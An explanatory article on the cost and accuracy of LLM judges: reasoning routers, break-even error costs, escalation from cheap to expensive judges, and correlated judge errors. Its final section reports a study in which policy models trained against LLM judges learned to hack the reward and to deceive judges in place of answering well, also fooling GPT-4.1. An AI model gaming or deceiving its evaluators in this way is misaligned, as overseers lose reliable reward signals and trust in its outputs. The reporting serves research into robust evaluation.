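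Reasoning is redundant when the difference between responses is obvious. For example, the judge rejected a response that attributed the colour of Mars to copper oxide instead of iron oxide, both with and without reasoning.

Reasoning can also mislead a judge. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant considerations. On a medical question about testing vibration sense, the reasoning judge chose the wrong option and then preferred the response that agreed with it. The short-explanation judge got this case right, but partly because it preferred the more detailed response, which had also caused its error on the factors of 7.

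### Choosing which cases get long reasoning

These results suggest using long reasoning only where it is likely to correct a wrong verdict. Zhang and colleagues trained a router, RACER (Robust Adaptive Cost-Efficient Routing), to do this. It is a small neural network that takes as input a numerical representation of the question and both responses, then picks a mode before judging starts. They trained it on about 40,000 comparisons that the judge had already made in both modes.

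The basic objective is to maximise expected accuracy within a budget:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[r(z,a,l)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(z,a)] \leq C.$$

Here $z$ is the question with its two responses, and $l$ is the correct preference. The router's policy $\pi$ picks the mode $a$, which is 1 for long reasoning and 0 for a short explanation. The reward $r$ is 1 if the verdict matches $l$ and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is the token use relative to a short explanation. A budget of $C = 4$ allows, on average, four times as many tokens as a short explanation uses.

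Training enforces the token budget through a per-token penalty $\lambda$, which rises when the router exceeds the budget. Apart from some adjustments for stable training, the router should use long reasoning when the expected gain in accuracy is greater than $\lambda$ times the number of extra tokens.

A router can fail if the mix of cases changes after training. With the 4B model, long reasoning used 3.4 times as many tokens as a short explanation on one set of safety prompts, and 4.7 times as many on another dataset. If the budget were an average of twice the tokens of a short explanation, a router trained on the safety prompts could send about 42% of cases to long reasoning. If it sent the same share of the second dataset, it would average 2.5 times the tokens of a short explanation and exceed the budget.

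RACER guards against this by planning for the worst mix of cases within some distance of the training data:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\tilde\rho \in \mathcal{U}} \mathbb{E}_{\tilde\rho}[r] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{\tilde\rho \in \mathcal{U}} \mathbb{E}_{\tilde\rho}[c] \leq C, \qquad \mathcal{U} = \{\tilde\rho : D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde\rho \,\|\, \rho_n) \leq \delta\}.$$

The set $\mathcal{U}$ contains every mix $\tilde\rho$ whose KL divergence from the training mix $\rho_n$ is at most $\delta$. KL divergence measures how much two distributions differ. The router must maximise its accuracy on the least favourable mix in $\mathcal{U}$ and stay within budget on the most expensive one.

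Training gives extra weight to cases that the router gets wrong and to cases that cost a lot. The accuracy weight is proportional to $e^{-r/\tau}$, so with $\tau = 1$ a wrong verdict counts 2.7 times as much as a right one. If the router is right on 80% of cases, its errors make up about 40% of the weighted data instead of 20%.

When Zhang and colleagues trained on the safety prompts and tested on the more expensive dataset, the version with only the cost guard stayed within budget but was less accurate than the versions without that guard. They turned the cost guard off for their tests on the three standard benchmarks, so those results reflect only the accuracy guard.

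The table compares RACER with three earlier routers at a budget of 4. Each cell gives accuracy, then cost relative to that of a short explanation.

| Qwen3 model | RACER | RouteLLM-MF | M-IRT | RouterBench-KNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 72.2%, 3.6 | 69.4%, 3.8 | 71.6%, 3.4 | 71.3%, 2.6 |
| 4B | 85.8%, 3.4 | 84.7%, 3.4 | 84.3%, 2.7 | 84.1%, 2.5 |
| 8B | 90.0%, 3.9 | 88.2%, 4.1 | 88.9%, 3.4 | 86.8%, 2.6 |

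RACER was the most accurate with every model, but it cost more than RouterBench-KNN and M-IRT, which may explain part of its lead over them. RouteLLM-MF is a fairer comparison because it cost about as much as RACER, which was 1.1 to 2.8 points more accurate. These costs cover the judge's tokens but not the 4-billion-parameter model that prepares the router's input.

A good router can score higher than using the reasoning judge on every case, because it can avoid some of the cases where reasoning misleads the judge. With a pair of Llama-based judges, RACER reached 80.9% at 2.9 times the cost of the cheap judge. Using the reasoning judge on every case gave 79.9% at 4.1 times the cost, and choosing cases for it at random gave 76.1% at 3.2 times.

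Simply asking the judge whether it needed to reason did not work. All three Qwen3 models answered yes more than 99% of the time.

### What a wrong verdict has to cost

A token budget leaves open how large the budget should be, which depends on the harm done by a wrong verdict. Suppose a wrong verdict costs $L$ on average. A judge with accuracy $p$ and price $k$ then has an expected total cost of $k + (1-p)L$ per case. A heavy judge $h$ is worth using instead of a light judge $l$ when

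$$(p_h - p_l)\,L > k_h - k_l, \qquad \text{or} \qquad L > \frac{k_h - k_l}{p_h - p_l}.$$

In a hypothetical example, a light judge is 85% accurate and costs \$0.01 per case, while a heavy judge is 92% accurate and costs \$0.25. The heavy judge costs \$0.24 more and avoids an average of 0.07 errors per case, so it saves money only if an error costs more than about \$3.43.

The developer could also run the light judge on every case and send a fifth of them to the heavy judge. This costs \$0.01 + 0.2 × \$0.25 = \$0.06 per case. If it raises accuracy to 90%, each avoided error costs \$0.05 / 0.05 = \$1.00. Using the heavy judge on every case instead costs another \$0.19 per case and raises accuracy by two more points, so each additional avoided error costs \$9.50.

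| Total cost per case, including errors | Error costs \$0.50 | Error costs \$5 | Error costs \$20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light judge only | **\$0.09** | \$0.76 | \$3.01 |
| Send a fifth to the heavy judge | \$0.11 | **\$0.56** | \$2.06 |
| Heavy judge only | \$0.29 | \$0.65 | **\$1.85** |

Once escalation is possible, two thresholds replace the \$3.43 one. The light judge alone is cheapest if an error costs less than \$1.00, escalation is cheapest between \$1.00 and \$9.50, and the heavy judge is cheapest above \$9.50.

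Escalation works this well only if the developer picks the right fifth. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, give a formula for the error rate after escalation:

$$e = (1-d)\,e_l + d\,e_h + \mathrm{Cov}(D, E_h) - \mathrm{Cov}(D, E_l).$$

Here $d$ is the share of cases escalated, $e_l$ and $e_h$ are the two judges' error rates, $D$ is 1 for an escalated case, and $E_l$ and $E_h$ are 1 where the respective judge is wrong. If the escalated fifth is chosen at random, both covariances are zero and the error rate is 13.6%. Each avoided error then costs \$3.57, slightly more than with the heavy judge alone, because the developer also pays for the light judge's verdicts that the heavy judge replaces. The error rate falls to 10% only if the light judge does badly on the escalated cases and the heavy judge does much better. For example, the light judge might be wrong on 40%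 of them and the heavy judge on 15%.

The loss $L$ is usually the hardest number to estimate. Zellinger and Thomson estimate that a wrong medical diagnosis costs about \$333, based on malpractice payouts and how rarely an error leads to a lawsuit. That may approximate what an error costs the doctor, but it leaves out the harm to the patient. In a benchmark that averages hundreds of verdicts, $L$ for a single random error may be close to zero.

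The two kinds of error may also need separate weights. In Im's study of customer-service agents, GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy document caught every forbidden write but rejected most good runs. Whether that judge is worth using depends on how much a forbidden refund costs compared with having a person review a good run.

### Escalation with real judges

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested escalation with a much larger price gap. The light judge, JEV, returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text. It cost \$0.044 per 1,000 judgments, while the heavy judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, cost \$12.18. Applying the break-even formula to the paper's results gives very different thresholds for the same two judges. The last two columns use a subset of 990 items for which a person reviewed every label that either judge contradicted.

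| Benchmark | GPT-6's lead, original labels | Break-even cost of an error | GPT-6's lead, reviewed labels | Break-even cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 14.6 points | \$0.08 | 16.0 points | \$0.08 |
| HaluEval (answers checked against evidence) | 1.1 points | \$1.10 | 2.5 points | \$0.49 |
| RewardBench | 0.0 points | None | 3.0 points | \$0.40 |

These thresholds use each judge's average fee across the three benchmarks, so they are approximate. On RewardBench, GPT-6 seemed to offer no benefit until the review corrected the labels. When two judges are close in accuracy, a few wrong labels can change which one looks worth buying.

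JEV was competitive when the judge could decide from the text alone, but fell behind when the judge had to work out the answer, as in maths, code and logic puzzles. Its confidence was usually lower on the cases it got wrong. Li and colleagues therefore accepted its verdict when its confidence, averaged over both orders of the answers, was at least 0.9, and sent the other cases to GPT-6. For two new sets of questions, they used 100 labelled pairs from each to choose stricter thresholds.

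| Test pairs | JEV | Escalation | GPT-6 | Cases escalated | Fee relative to GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 25% | 27% |
| JudgeBench (270) | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 65% | 67% |
| Two new sets (570) | 76.1% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 74% | 76% |

Escalation saved the most on sets where JEV was already good enough. On the harder sets, it kept nearly all of GPT-6's accuracy only by calling GPT-6 on most cases.

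The threshold has to be chosen using the same kind of work that the judges will evaluate. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the heavy judge, Li and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.7 using 96 labelled pairs, only 32 of them from JudgeBench. Accuracy on JudgeBench was 4.8 points lower than with GPT-5.6 Sol alone. Confidence is also less reliable when the wrong answer is more elaborate in style. JEV was wrong on 7.9% of its confident verdicts on such pairs, compared with 1.5% when the better answer was more elaborate.

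### Delay and shared errors

The break-even formula leaves out the time spent waiting for a verdict. If a second of delay costs $v$ and the heavy judge takes $\Delta t$ seconds longer, the condition becomes

$$(p_h - p_l)\,L > k_h - k_l + v\,\Delta t.$$

In the hypothetical example, if the heavy judge takes 30 seconds longer and time is worth \$1 a minute, the delay adds \$0.50 per case and raises the threshold from \$3.43 to \$10.57. Zellinger and Thomson found a similar effect for models that solve hard maths problems. When waiting was free, reasoning models were worth using once an error cost \$0.01 to \$0.20 (the paper gives both figures). With time priced at up to \$5 a minute, the threshold was about \$10.

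Escalation doesn't always reduce the delay, because an escalated case has to wait for both judges. On the harder of Li and colleagues' two new sets, where 89% of cases went to GPT-6, the median time was 2.41 seconds with escalation and 2.35 seconds with GPT-6 alone.

The two judges' accuracy rates also don't show how many errors escalation can fix. In the hypothetical example, the light judge is wrong on 15 cases in 100 and the heavy judge on 8. Perfect escalation would reach 92% accuracy if those 8 are all among the 15, and 100% if the judges are never wrong on the same case. On JudgeBench, GPT-6 was wrong on 15 of the 75 pairs that JEV got wrong, so picking the right judge for every pair would have given 95.7% accuracy.

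*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) found far more overlap in errors. It compared JEV with three fast, lower-priced LLM judges on 5,003 rubric verdicts. Where JEV was most confidently wrong, 96.0% of the LLM verdicts repeated its answer, versus the 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. Escalating from JEV to these judges beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even with the threshold chosen in hindsight.

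The two studies are compatible. GPT-6 can correct JEV on JudgeBench because it can work out answers that JEV can't. Most of Rao and Callison-Burch's criteria instead require a rating, such as the quality of an essay, and the LLM judges were often no more accurate than JEV. Some of the shared errors may also come from the labels, since human raters can follow conventions that aren't in the rubric.

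Adding more judges does not remove shared errors either. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine judges was equivalent to only about two independent votes, and the best single judge beat the panel. Shared errors can also distort the break-even calculation if a developer uses the heavy judge's verdicts as reference labels, because every mistake that both judges make then counts as a correct verdict for both.

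### When a model trains against the judge

The formula treats a judge's accuracy as fixed, but training against the judge changes the responses it has to grade. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using the scores of a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as a stand-in for correct verdicts. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce those scores, then used the judges to reward other models' answers to general requests. In the table, agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, scaled so that 100 is perfect and 0 is chance.

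| Judge used as the reward | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-120b's scores for the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned without gpt-oss-120b's traces | 86.0 | Never became high |
| 4B, reasoning learned from gpt-oss-120b's traces | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning learned from gpt-oss-120b's traces | 89.3 | Kept rising |

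Agreement on a fixed set of responses did not predict which judge would work in training. The 14B judge with rubrics had the highest agreement, yet the models trained against it learned to hack the reward. Models trained against the 4B reasoning judge, which had the lowest agreement, kept getting higher scores from gpt-oss-120b. Larger judges without reasoning only delayed the hacking.

The rising scores were misleading too. The researchers read 100 responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained against the 4B reasoning judge and found that it had learned to deceive judges instead of answering well. Rewriting gpt-oss-120b's instructions to target the deception did not stop it. The same responses also fooled GPT-4.1, which preferred them to a baseline model's about 90% of the time on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard.

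This may be another case of shared errors. The successful judges had learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and may have picked up its weaknesses along with its standards, which could explain why a model that learned to fool the small judge also fooled the large one. The reasoning judge also needed as many GPUs as the model in training.

A developer who trains against a judge therefore has to measure its accuracy again on the trained model's responses. The reference labels for that test should come from people or a rule-based check, because a stronger LLM judge may also misjudge those responses.
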